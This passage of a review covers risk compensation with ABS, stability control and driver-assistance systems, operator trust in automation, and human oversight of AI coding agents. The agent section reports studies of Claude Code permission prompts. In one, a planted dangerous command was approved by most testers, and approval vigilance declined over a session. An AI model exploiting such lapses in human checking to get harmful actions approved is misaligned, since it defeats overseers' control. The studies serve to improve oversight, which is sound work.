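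Kahane and Dang summarise work by Harless and Hoffer, who found that the early increase in run-off-road crashes was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998 the excess had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought that drinking drivers had been slower to learn how ABS works. The excess was especially large among those with a history of risky driving, which would also fit risk compensation. But it is hard to see why these drivers would have stopped compensating within three years.

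NHTSA also looked for behavioural changes directly, using a driving simulator and long-term observation of ordinary drivers on the road, and found little evidence that ABS made people drive more aggressively. The taxi studies suggest that it did for taxi drivers, perhaps because they spend so many hours at the wheel and are more often in a hurry.

Another possibility is that drivers were steering as they always had. Without ABS, a driver who brakes in panic and steers sharply keeps sliding straight ahead, because the front wheels have locked. With ABS the car turns, and may leave the road. On a wet surface, hard braking already uses most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a sideways slide. Fatal side impacts with trees, poles and other fixed objects rose by 30% in cars, and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads, which fits this account well.

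There is little direct evidence of such panic steering. NHTSA's simulator and road studies found few cases in which it took a car with ABS off the road. Färber and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which 77 drivers new to ABS performed five manoeuvres. When an obstacle appeared suddenly, most only braked, even if they knew that they also had to steer. When drivers in the trial braked in a bend, cars without ABS left the road about 2.7 times as often as cars with it. Kahane and Dang concluded that they still had no convincing explanation for the extra run-off-road crashes.

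Run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads were more common with ABS in all four groups of cars that the researchers compared. One group consisted of models that had dropped ABS as standard equipment, and those models are unlikely to have all become less sporty at the same time. This largely rules out the explanation that manufacturers had introduced ABS at the same time as more powerful engines or a sportier image.

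Differences between drivers who buy safer cars and those who don't can also distort the results. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 270 switched to a car with ABS. They modelled the choice of equipment and the chance of a crash together, using insurance discounts and earlier ownership to help separate the two. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy ABS and airbags. Simply comparing drivers with and without the equipment would therefore make it look more effective than it is, and this bias makes the extra run-off-road crashes harder to explain.

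In Winston and colleagues' model, neither ABS nor airbags had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had exchanged the added safety for faster trips. But they did not measure how fast anyone drove, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That range includes both no benefit and everything that engineers had predicted. For ABS and collisions, the standard error was three times the size of the estimate. The study is useful evidence about who buys safety equipment, but it provides little evidence about whether those drivers compensate for it.

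### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses much of the same hardware as ABS, but its crash record is far better. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to slide, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course, whether or not the driver is braking. Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, compared models just before and just after ESC became standard. ESC reduced involvement in fatal crashes by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks.

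Part of the reason may be that, as Sivinski notes, ESC acts so quickly and discreetly that drivers often don't know it has activated. People rarely respond to safety changes they cannot see, so a driver who didn't notice the car correcting a slide has little reason to go faster next time. Drivers can, however, feel ABS working through the pedal.

The contrast in visibility between ABS and ESC is less sharp than it seems. Early stability systems lit or flashed a lamp when they acted, as Färber and colleagues explain. ABS acts only during hard braking, which most people seldom need, so many owners must have formed their opinion of it from advertising or hearsay, and they could have done the same with ESC. ESC's better record also has two simpler explanations. It needs no special technique, so drivers can't spoil its effect by pumping the pedal. It also corrects the sideways slides that ABS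 alone often cannot stop, and these lead to many fatal crashes. ESC would probably have saved more lives than ABS even if drivers had compensated equally for both. To isolate the effect of invisibility, researchers would have to compare the speeds of drivers who know they have ESC with those of drivers who have it without knowing.

The crash figures also don't rule out some adjustment by drivers. By Peltzman's argument, it could show up as more harm to people outside the car. Sivinski found that cars with ESC had 9% more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and light trucks with ESC had 11% more. Neither increase was statistically significant, but an earlier evaluation using some of the same data had also found a small increase. NHTSA decided to keep watching this type of crash.

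Hidden interventions also give drivers no warning to slow down. Designers of traction control, a related system that limits wheelspin, included a lamp partly so that drivers would notice when they reached the limit of grip and avoid it in future. Porsche developed a display that showed drivers how much grip remained, and relied on drivers to adjust their driving. In 1998, Färber and colleagues could find no study of how either approach changed people's driving.

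## Do drivers use up the safety of driver-assistance systems?

Driver-assistance systems can brake, steer or sound an alarm when the driver has done nothing, whereas anti-lock brakes help a driver who is already braking. People could therefore respond to driver-assistance systems by paying less attention as well as by driving faster.

Some of these systems act only in an emergency. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is close. Lane departure prevention steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, work continuously once the driver switches them on. Carmakers combine these two as partial automation, under names such as Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has studied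 both kinds of system. IIHS (2024) points out that most drivers leave the emergency features on all the time but use partial automation only occasionally.

A driver may own a car with automatic emergency braking for years without ever feeling it activate, but can learn what adaptive cruise control can do in an hour on the highway. If people compensate mainly for changes they notice and can benefit from, they should adapt more to systems that operate continuously than to those that act only in emergencies.

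### Speeding with cruise control

*Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 40 drivers from the Boston area who borrowed a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the likelihood of speeding was 77% under manual control, 95% with adaptive cruise control on, and 96% with lane centering added.

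IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), an earlier account of the same work, reports that speeders in 55 mph zones averaged about 8 mph over the limit and that cruise control added only a little more than 1 mph. Under a common formula for crash outcomes, that increase corresponds to a 10% higher risk of a fatal crash, if nothing else changes.

Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, recorded 24 people for a month each, over about 38,000 miles. Half drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and half a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation. On controlled-access highways, each spell of speeding lasted almost three times as long with the automation on. This overstates the change in drivers' choices, because cruise control holds the speed they set, whereas under manual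 control the speed dips below the limit now and then, which ends the spell. The amount by which people exceeded the limit better reflects the speed they chose, and it was about 1.3 times as large with automation. Drivers in this study typically exceeded the limit by around 4 mph on such roads, so the increase was again roughly 1 mph.

Drivers chose when to switch the systems on, and may have done so when the road was clear and they intended to go fast. Monfort and colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking only at free-flowing traffic. The buttons may also have affected speeds, because both cars in the Boston study let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph. Someone who would have driven at 58 mph might settle for 60, and a cruise control that learned from the driver could store that extra speed as a preference.

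Drivers may regain some of the safety margin by following at a greater distance. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) lists simulator and road studies in which people using adaptive cruise control left longer gaps, braked harshly less often and changed lanes less. Suppose a driver at 100 km/h goes 1 mph faster but follows half a second farther back. The higher speed adds about 2 metres to the braking distance, while the longer gap adds 14 metres of clear road. This driver is less likely to hit the car in front but has slightly less margin for other hazards, such as a sharp bend or a pedestrian.

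### Attention with lane centering

Drivers also use up some of their safety margin by looking away from the road, which can't be detected by measuring speed. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), a joint study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist for four weeks and filmed them. Analysts noted when drivers on limited-access highways were doing something that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by the version they had used.

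| Share of driving time spent distracted | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, manual driving | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, manual driving | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, manual driving | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight their distraction had more than tripled. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist.

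The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours, so 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, and a single long distraction could account for much of it. The overall increase in group A was not statistically significant. Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, which makes its high rate more believable, but it differed from the other groups in several ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. It is therefore unclear whether the software, the training or the people made the difference.

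Drivers were not consistently more distracted with adaptive cruise control alone than in manual driving, so automatic steering seems to be what frees people to do other things. This fits Fuller's account of how drivers respond to an easier task. But the video can't show whether a driver who reached for a sandwich had judged it safe or had stopped thinking about the road.

### Drivers learn the reminders

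Carmakers use attention reminders to keep drivers watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, the car displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, alarms followed, and finally the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

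In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Half of the warnings came when drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated. Of those, 16 ended in a lockout, and 12 of the lockouts involved the same driver.

The rate of initial reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how small a nudge was enough. They also looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. A carmaker that counted only escalations would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

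The reminders followed a fixed rule, and the drivers learned it in only a few weeks. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 drivers, one of whom caused most of the lockouts. Still, it is hard to explain by chance or a change in traffic why the drivers responded faster and were distracted for longer at a time.

### Two warnings, two responses

Most of these trials had fewer than 50 drivers. Yang, Agarwal and Konana, in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, used data from sensors in 195,743 cars that one large carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019. They compared cars without driver assistance to cars with one of two kinds of warning. Blind-spot detection shows a light when another car is alongside. Lane departure and forward collision warnings prompt the driver to correct course or brake at once.

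Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports that drivers with blind-spot detection braked hard 6.76% less often and sped 9.34% less often than drivers without assistance. Those with lane departure and forward collision warnings braked hard 5.65% more often and sped 5.34% more often. Both effects grew with experience. With each extra month of use, speeding fell by 0.40% with blind-spot detection and rose by 0.32% with lane departure warnings.

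Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much time each warning gives the driver to think. An urgent alarm produces a reflex, from which the driver learns little, while a light in the mirror leaves time to reason about the danger. This is plausible, but data from a car's sensors can't show whether drivers reasoned this way. Drivers with a lane departure alarm may instead rely on it to tell them when they have drifted too far.

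Some of the extra hard braking may also be what the designers wanted, since a forward collision warning is supposed to make people brake. Speeding is better evidence of compensation. According to New Atlas, the researchers counted a driver as speeding when the car was going well above the average speed of traffic on the same stretch of road, whatever the posted limit. Their figures would therefore not capture speeding on a road where everyone speeds.

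Buyers who choose different equipment may drive differently regardless of that equipment. The researchers controlled for vehicle features and demographics, but they could not control for everything. A fixed difference between buyers would not grow month by month, so the trends are more convincing than the averages. But the trends still average over drivers who respond in opposite ways, as Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios found in their sixty interviews.

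### The crash records

If drivers used up all the safety these systems add, cars with them would crash as often as cars without them. The largest test comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator pool their data for analysis by MITRE, an independent research organisation. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

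For AEB, the researchers compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind, which AEB should not affect. If, for every 100 times they were hit from behind, cars without AEB hit 100 vehicles and cars with AEB hit 51, the reduction would be 49%. This is almost exactly what the researchers found after adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and weather. They used the same comparison group for the other systems.

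| Equipment and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting the vehicle in front | −49.1% | −55.3% | −41.8% |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −8.5% | −7.9% | −10.0% |
| Lane departure warning only, leaving the road | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping, leaving the road | −5.3% | −9.2% | no clear effect |
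| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering, leaving the road | −4.4% | −10.6% | −12% |

In the pedestrian row, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.

These reductions were measured in real traffic, so they already include any change in how people drove. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many crashes AEB would prevent if people drove exactly as before. If, for illustration, engineers had expected it to prevent 70% of rear-end crashes, a result of 49% would give a feedback parameter f of −0.3, meaning that drivers had used up 30% of the expected benefit.

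The comparison group has the same weakness as in the anti-lock brake studies. If AEB made cars 10% more likely to get hit from behind, a true reduction of 44% would look like 49%, so most of the benefit would remain. More seriously, a study of rear-end crashes would not count other kinds of crashes caused by drivers' overconfidence.

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) linked all vehicles registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police reports covering every type of crash. They compared versions of the same model that gained driver assistance in different years. For example, the most expensive Acura MDX got it in model year 2015, the middle version in 2018, and the cheapest not at all in that period. This comparison removes many differences between buyers, since people who buy the most expensive version probably differ less from one model year to the next than they do from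 people who buy the cheapest.

Cars with driver assistance had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal accidents involving several vehicles, the estimate was close to zero, but the data were consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. Mileage did not change significantly, so the reductions were not due to people driving less.

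Maheshri and Winston had argued for compensation in their earlier study of anti-lock brakes, but they did not measure it separately here. Their 11 to 14% figure includes the effects of drivers texting more because the car can brake for itself and of drivers becoming more careful after a warning. The study also treats AEB, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind-spot systems as one package. If a version gained better headlights in the same year as the package, the effect of the headlights would be counted as part of the effect of driver assistance.

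### Partial automation adds little

Better headlights may explain why Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer rear-end crashes than those with AEB in a study by Cicchino. On limited-access highways, where drivers mostly use partial automation, Rogues with AEB hit the vehicle in front 49% less often per mile than those without any crash avoidance system, and Rogues with partial automation did so 62% less often. But the cars with partial automation had the same advantage on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have it on. They were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark.

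Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane departure crashes in BMWs. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, also found no further reduction in insurance claims when BMW or Nissan added lane centering to the other features. In the PARTS figures for leaving the road, cars with lane centering likewise did about as well as cars with lane keeping alone.

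Drivers may have cancelled the benefit of partial automation by paying less attention, or the benefit may have been small to begin with. AEB already prevents many of the crashes that partial automation could prevent, and both rely on similar sensors, which can fail in the same situations. An effect would also be hard to detect in insurance data. In the Volvo trial, people used Pilot Assist for roughly a quarter of their highway driving. If it halved crashes during that time, crashes on such roads would fall by about 12%. Interstates account for only about a tenth of American crashes, so total crashes would fall by about 1%.

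### Why emergency braking keeps most of its benefit

The behavioural studies and the crash records mostly cover different systems. People speed and look away when a system is doing some of the driving, but most of the measured reduction in crashes comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which they rarely notice. AEB is also active on every trip unless the driver turns it off. In the Volvo trial, drivers were in full manual control for more than three-fifths of the time, so any bad habits limited to automated driving would have affected less than two-fifths of it.

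AEB also protects people from mistakes that adaptation makes more common. If a driver looks at a phone for longer because the car is steering, AEB can still stop the car when traffic ahead brakes. This may be why crash records show so little harm from the distraction seen in the trials. With AEB, a driver can also grow less attentive for months without having a crash that would prompt a change, as in Rasmussen's example of a plant with several defences.

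PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) repeats earlier estimates that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced rear-end crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25 and by 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. The reverse would be expected if young drivers, as the group with the strongest motives to compensate, were using up the benefit. The new analysis found that cars with AEB made up a larger than expected share of the cars that hit another vehicle from behind on curves and on snow or ice. Drivers might trust the system too much in these conditions, but tyres also have less grip and sensors may detect less. PARTS could not tell these explanations apart or confirm that AEB was switched on.

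Newer versions of AEB prevent more crashes. AEB reduced crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023, so any growth in compensation has been too small to outweigh the improvements. However, owners of the newest cars have had the least time to adapt. Drivers may also rely on AEB more once they know it can handle higher speeds. According to Maheshri and colleagues, a US rule will require new cars, starting with the 2030 models, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

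### Designs that limit adaptation

Cooperative steering lets a driver make small corrections while lane centering stays on. Without it, turning the wheel switches the support off, which gives people a reason to stop steering. During the Volvo trial, a software update increased how much drivers could steer before lane centering dropped out. Group A, which drove before the update, had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight. Group B, which drove after it, kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time, but its eating, grooming and similar activities rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of the time. The evidence is thin, but cooperative steering may keep people's hands on the wheel without keeping their eyes on the road.

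Watching the driver's eyes addresses that problem more directly than measuring force on the wheel. In *Behavioral adaptation in the face of advanced driver distraction warnings*, Koniakowsky expects warnings based on the driver's attention to become standard in new cars soon, partly because of regulation. Drivers could no longer satisfy such a system by nudging the wheel, though they could still learn how long it lets them look away. A warning that adjusts to the driver's state would be harder to learn, but its effect on behaviour was still unclear when Reinmueller studied such systems for a 2019 dissertation. The Tesla drivers responded to reminders within about three seconds on average, so designers can clearly change what people do, but it is difficult to reward attention itself instead of a gesture that stands for it.

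Agarwal suggests repeating lane departure warnings after the car has returned to its lane, when the driver has time to think about what happened. Nobody seems to have tested this on the road.

Speeding is easier to limit, because a car can compare its speed with the posted limit. Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024) reports that the European Union has required speed assistance in all new vehicles since July 2024. These systems tell drivers the limit and warn them when they exceed it. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) describes speed warnings as effective at reducing speeding. Seven in ten drivers whose cars give visual speed alerts keep them on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024).

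Manufacturers could go further and stop adaptive cruise control from accepting a set speed above the limit. This would prevent the kind of extra speeding seen in the Boston trial, at least while the system was on. But IIHS warned that such a restriction might discourage risky drivers from using adaptive cruise control at all. They could then speed just as much under manual control, without the longer following distance.

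## How does trust change as operators gain experience with automation?

People often trust new automation before they have tried it, and their trust usually grows as long as they see it work. Growing trust could explain why some drivers in the Volvo trial were more distracted after two weeks with automatic steering. Operators who trust the automation more may also override it less often, so a controller that learns from overrides would receive fewer corrections.

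### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Trust influences how much operators rely on automation, but as Lee and See explain in *Trust in automation* (2004), so do workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the automation on. A driver who trusts cruise control may leave it off because the trip is short, and a driver who distrusts it may use it anyway because the drive is tiring.

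Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust that was well calibrated can become miscalibrated when the automation changes. An operator whose trust in a learning controller is based on its behavior in January may trust it too much or too little in June if that behavior has changed.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. An operator who relies on automation sees it work, which builds trust, while one who leaves it off learns little about it. This applies especially to automation that carries out actions, because an operator running a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would run it. A small initial difference in trust can therefore grow. One operator switches the controller on, sees it do well and trusts it more, while a slightly warier colleague stays with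 manual control and may come to trust it less. Lee and See suggest that this may be why people differ so much in their trust of the same equipment.

People may also monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so they miss some of the faults that ought to reduce their trust, and their trust can keep growing. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship was off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

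### Why monitoring falls

Checking less is partly sensible. Checks on a device that fails once in 10 uses will often find a fault, but almost every check on a device that fails once in 10,000 uses is wasted, and the operator probably has other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This suggests that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention than with laziness.

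Complacency is hard to recognise in ordinary work because an observer would need to know the automation's true failure rate to judge how much checking it needs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting failures and counting how many people notice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software for its user and can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

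Testers seem to have checked less carefully after a long run of harmless prompts, as research on complacency would predict. But they may also have been tired or bored by then, and the experiment did not measure their trust. Growing trust during the session can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. The testers also had less to lose than they would have on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, so a low rate of catching the command suited its case.

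Designers can counter complacency by periodically handing the task back to the operator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator using a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the benefit of periodic manual control.

### An illustrative model of trust

A simple model shows how experience could build trust and what could reduce it. The percentages are invented for illustration and do not come from data on people. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each use of the automation:

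- After a success, trust rises by 5% of its distance to 1: new trust = trust + 0.05 × (1 − trust).
- After a visible failure, trust falls by 40%: new trust = 0.6 × trust.

An operator whose trust starts at 0.5 gains 0.025 from the first success and slightly less from each one after that, because trust is closer to its maximum. After 40 successes, trust is about 0.94. One visible failure then cuts it to about 0.56, and the operator needs about 29 more successes to get back to 0.9.

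This pattern is roughly realistic. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes over time, and the gradual rise in the model is a step-by-step version of such an equation. The sudden fall is a simplification, since real operators lose trust gradually after a fault. The model also leaves out what people learn about a fault. When a fault persists, trust declines only until operators understand it and learn to work around it, even if the automation does not improve.

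In the model, trust also depends heavily on how many failures the operator notices. Suppose the automation fails after every 20 successes. If the operator notices every failure, trust eventually settles into a cycle, climbing to about 0.82 before each failure and dropping to about 0.49 after it. If the operator notices only one failure in five and counts the others as successes, trust climbs above 0.99 between noticed failures, even though the automation fails just as often.

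Neither of the model's rules includes the safety margin. If a cruise control starts with a two-second gap and shortens it by 0.02 seconds on every trip, the gap is 1.2 seconds after 40 trips. If nothing has visibly gone wrong, the driver's trust has risen from 0.5 to 0.94, the same as if the gap had stayed at two seconds. A controller that narrows the margin without visibly failing therefore keeps gaining trust, and the driver has no new reason to check it.

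Real drivers can see the gap and will brake if 1.2 seconds feels uncomfortable. A near miss can frighten a driver as much as a failure would, although in the model it would count as a success if the driver did not notice it. The model is therefore most useful for margins that operators can't easily see, such as the grip left on a wet road, and for changes so slow that each trip feels like the one before.

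### Does reliable automation make people take more risk?

Operators who trust a system may check it less and also take more risk. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied risk-taking with a game in which students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a small sum, but the balloon could burst at any time, and the student then lost everything earned on it. Pumping for longer before stopping therefore meant taking more risk. The averages below cover only balloons that did not burst.

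In the first experiment, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they told it to stop. The second experiment, with 43 students, varied how much control they had over starting the inflation. Students averaged 20.5 pumps when the computer started by itself, 21.2 when it told them when to press and which key to use, and 21.7 when they chose the moment but not the key. Students took slightly less risk when more of the task was automated. They also felt less in control as the automation increased, and in their analysis, Chen and Zhang attributed the whole effect to that feeling.

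The third experiment added a warning that flashed about halfway to the bursting point. The warning appeared on 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons, and the screen told the 51 students which rate applied.

| Chance of a warning | Average pumps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5 |
| 50% | 34.6 |
| 80% | 37.4 |

Chen and Zhang again attributed part of the effect to the feeling of control, which rose with reliability. But the warning also contained useful information. The balloon in this experiment could burst anywhere from the 20th pump to the 80th, and a warning at the 30th meant that it would last until at least the 54th. A student who understood this could keep pumping without taking much more risk. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The students seem to have used better warnings mainly to earn more rather than to burst fewer balloons, much as drivers can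 use better brakes to save time.

The experiments used a balloon worth a few cents, which is a poor substitute for a car, and the students read the automation's reliability on a screen instead of learning it over months of use. Even so, the results show that more automation does not always lead to more risk-taking. The students were more cautious when the computer took over more of the task, and took more risks when its warnings became more reliable. A learning controller may well become more reliable without taking over more of the task, which is the kind of change that led the students to take more risks.

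### Automation that steers trust

Automation can also adjust its behaviour to the operator's trust. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a model for this purpose using data from 196 players of an online game. Each player searched 45 buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot scouted each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but a player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, which the players did not know.

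The model treats each player's trust and workload as either high or low. It estimates trust from whether the player follows the recommendation and workload from how long the player takes to decide, because neither can be observed directly. According to the fitted model, 87% of players began with high trust, before they had seen the robot do anything. Players with high trust followed the recommendation 98% of the time, and players with low trust almost always rejected it. If a player rejects the first recommendation, the estimated chance that the player has high trust therefore falls from 87% to about 13%, ignoring any change in trust just before the decision.

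The robot can influence trust by changing how much information it shows. The lowest setting gives only its finding and recommendation, the middle one adds a reading of how dangerous the building seems, and the highest also adds seven thermal images so that players can judge for themselves. The control program chooses the setting to balance correct decisions against speed. If trust is probably high and the robot recommends light armour, a mistake could delay players by 20 seconds, so the program tends to show more information to prevent overtrust. A mistaken recommendation of heavy armour delays them by only 4 seconds, and there the version of the program that gave equal weight to both goals chose settings meant to raise trust.

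Akash and colleagues tested versions of the program on two more groups, of 100 and 97 players. With the program, players made more correct decisions than with the setting fixed at its lowest, and decided faster than with it fixed at its highest. They made fewer correct decisions than with the highest setting, so the program's advantage is that it lets designers choose how much accuracy to give up for speed.

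The model can't reliably distinguish trusting the robot from agreeing with it, because a player who studied the thermal images and reached the same conclusion as the robot would count as trusting it. The model also uses only the current estimate of trust and the robot's most recent success or failure. The game was far too short to show how trust develops over months.

Akash and colleagues' program was designed to help people decide correctly and quickly, but a company could instead make such a program penalise every override. It would then favour whatever display kept operators agreeing, even when the automation was wrong. Misplaced trust did the most harm when the robot recommended light armour. Yet in the fitted model, showing the least information best maintained high trust for that recommendation if the robot had just been right.

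### How experienced users oversee AI agents

AI coding agents provide some of the best data on how oversight changes with experience, because the software records every approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the program required approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

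Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.) The higher rate suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

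More frequent interruptions suggest, but do not prove, that people are watching more closely. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it only because they already had enough help. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with far more capable automation felt that they contributed too little, which may also lead them to intervene more than necessary.

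Longer turns could also explain the increase in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the agent took about 5 actions per instruction for novices and 12 for experts. If those figures applied to new and experienced users, a rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions. This comparison is only illustrative, because the analysis rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used the tool. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

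Users seem to examine some decisions much more closely than others. They approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, according to Anthropic's August figures. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not in itself indicate carelessness. But the experiment with planted commands suggests that many people would also approve a harmful one. Checking the plan would not protect them if the harmful command came up during a sensible plan.

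Approval rates will be harder to interpret as a measure of trust because, in August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A user who no longer approves each command may trust the agent more, or may never have changed the setting.

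## Do findings on drivers apply to professional operators?

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from motorists, who choose their own speed, usually drive unsupervised and benefit from any time they save. A worker in a power-station control room follows written procedures, sits beside colleagues, leaves a record of every command and often cannot choose how much the plant must produce. These differences affect how much of a safety margin an operator can use up, and in what way.

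### What changes when operating is a job

A driver who speeds up gets an immediate reward, while the safety gained by not speeding up is hard to feel. According to Issues in Science and Technology, it might mean having a certain type of accident once in 150 years instead of once in 100. A control-room worker doesn't go home earlier by running the plant closer to its limits, so the motive to trade safety for speed should be weaker. But the worker can still save effort, for instance by checking a gauge less often. Some professionals also have a motive for speed, such as taxi drivers, who earn more by arriving sooner.

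Procedures and recordings should also weaken compensation, since Hedlund expected little of it from people whose behaviour is tightly controlled. But these controls work better on actions than on attention. A log can show that an operator acknowledged an alarm, but not that the operator thought about it. Professionals also don't always follow procedures. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Normal Operations* explains that accidents are so rare that people who take risks may expect no bad outcome and have little reason to stop. People may also follow a rule only partly if it leaves them little autonomy or holds little interest for them.

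Drivers can also adjust their risk by taking the train or staying at home, whereas air traffic controllers on shift can only change how they work.

A colleague may catch an operator's mistake, which should protect the safety margin, but each of them may also assume that the other person or the automation is watching. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that relying on an imperfect automated aid can worsen the decisions of teams as well as individuals.

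When managers set the workload, an operator can't respond to a new protection by working faster, but the managers can respond by assigning more work. The operator then has less time for each check. An observer might call the reduced checking complacency, even though the operator didn't choose it.

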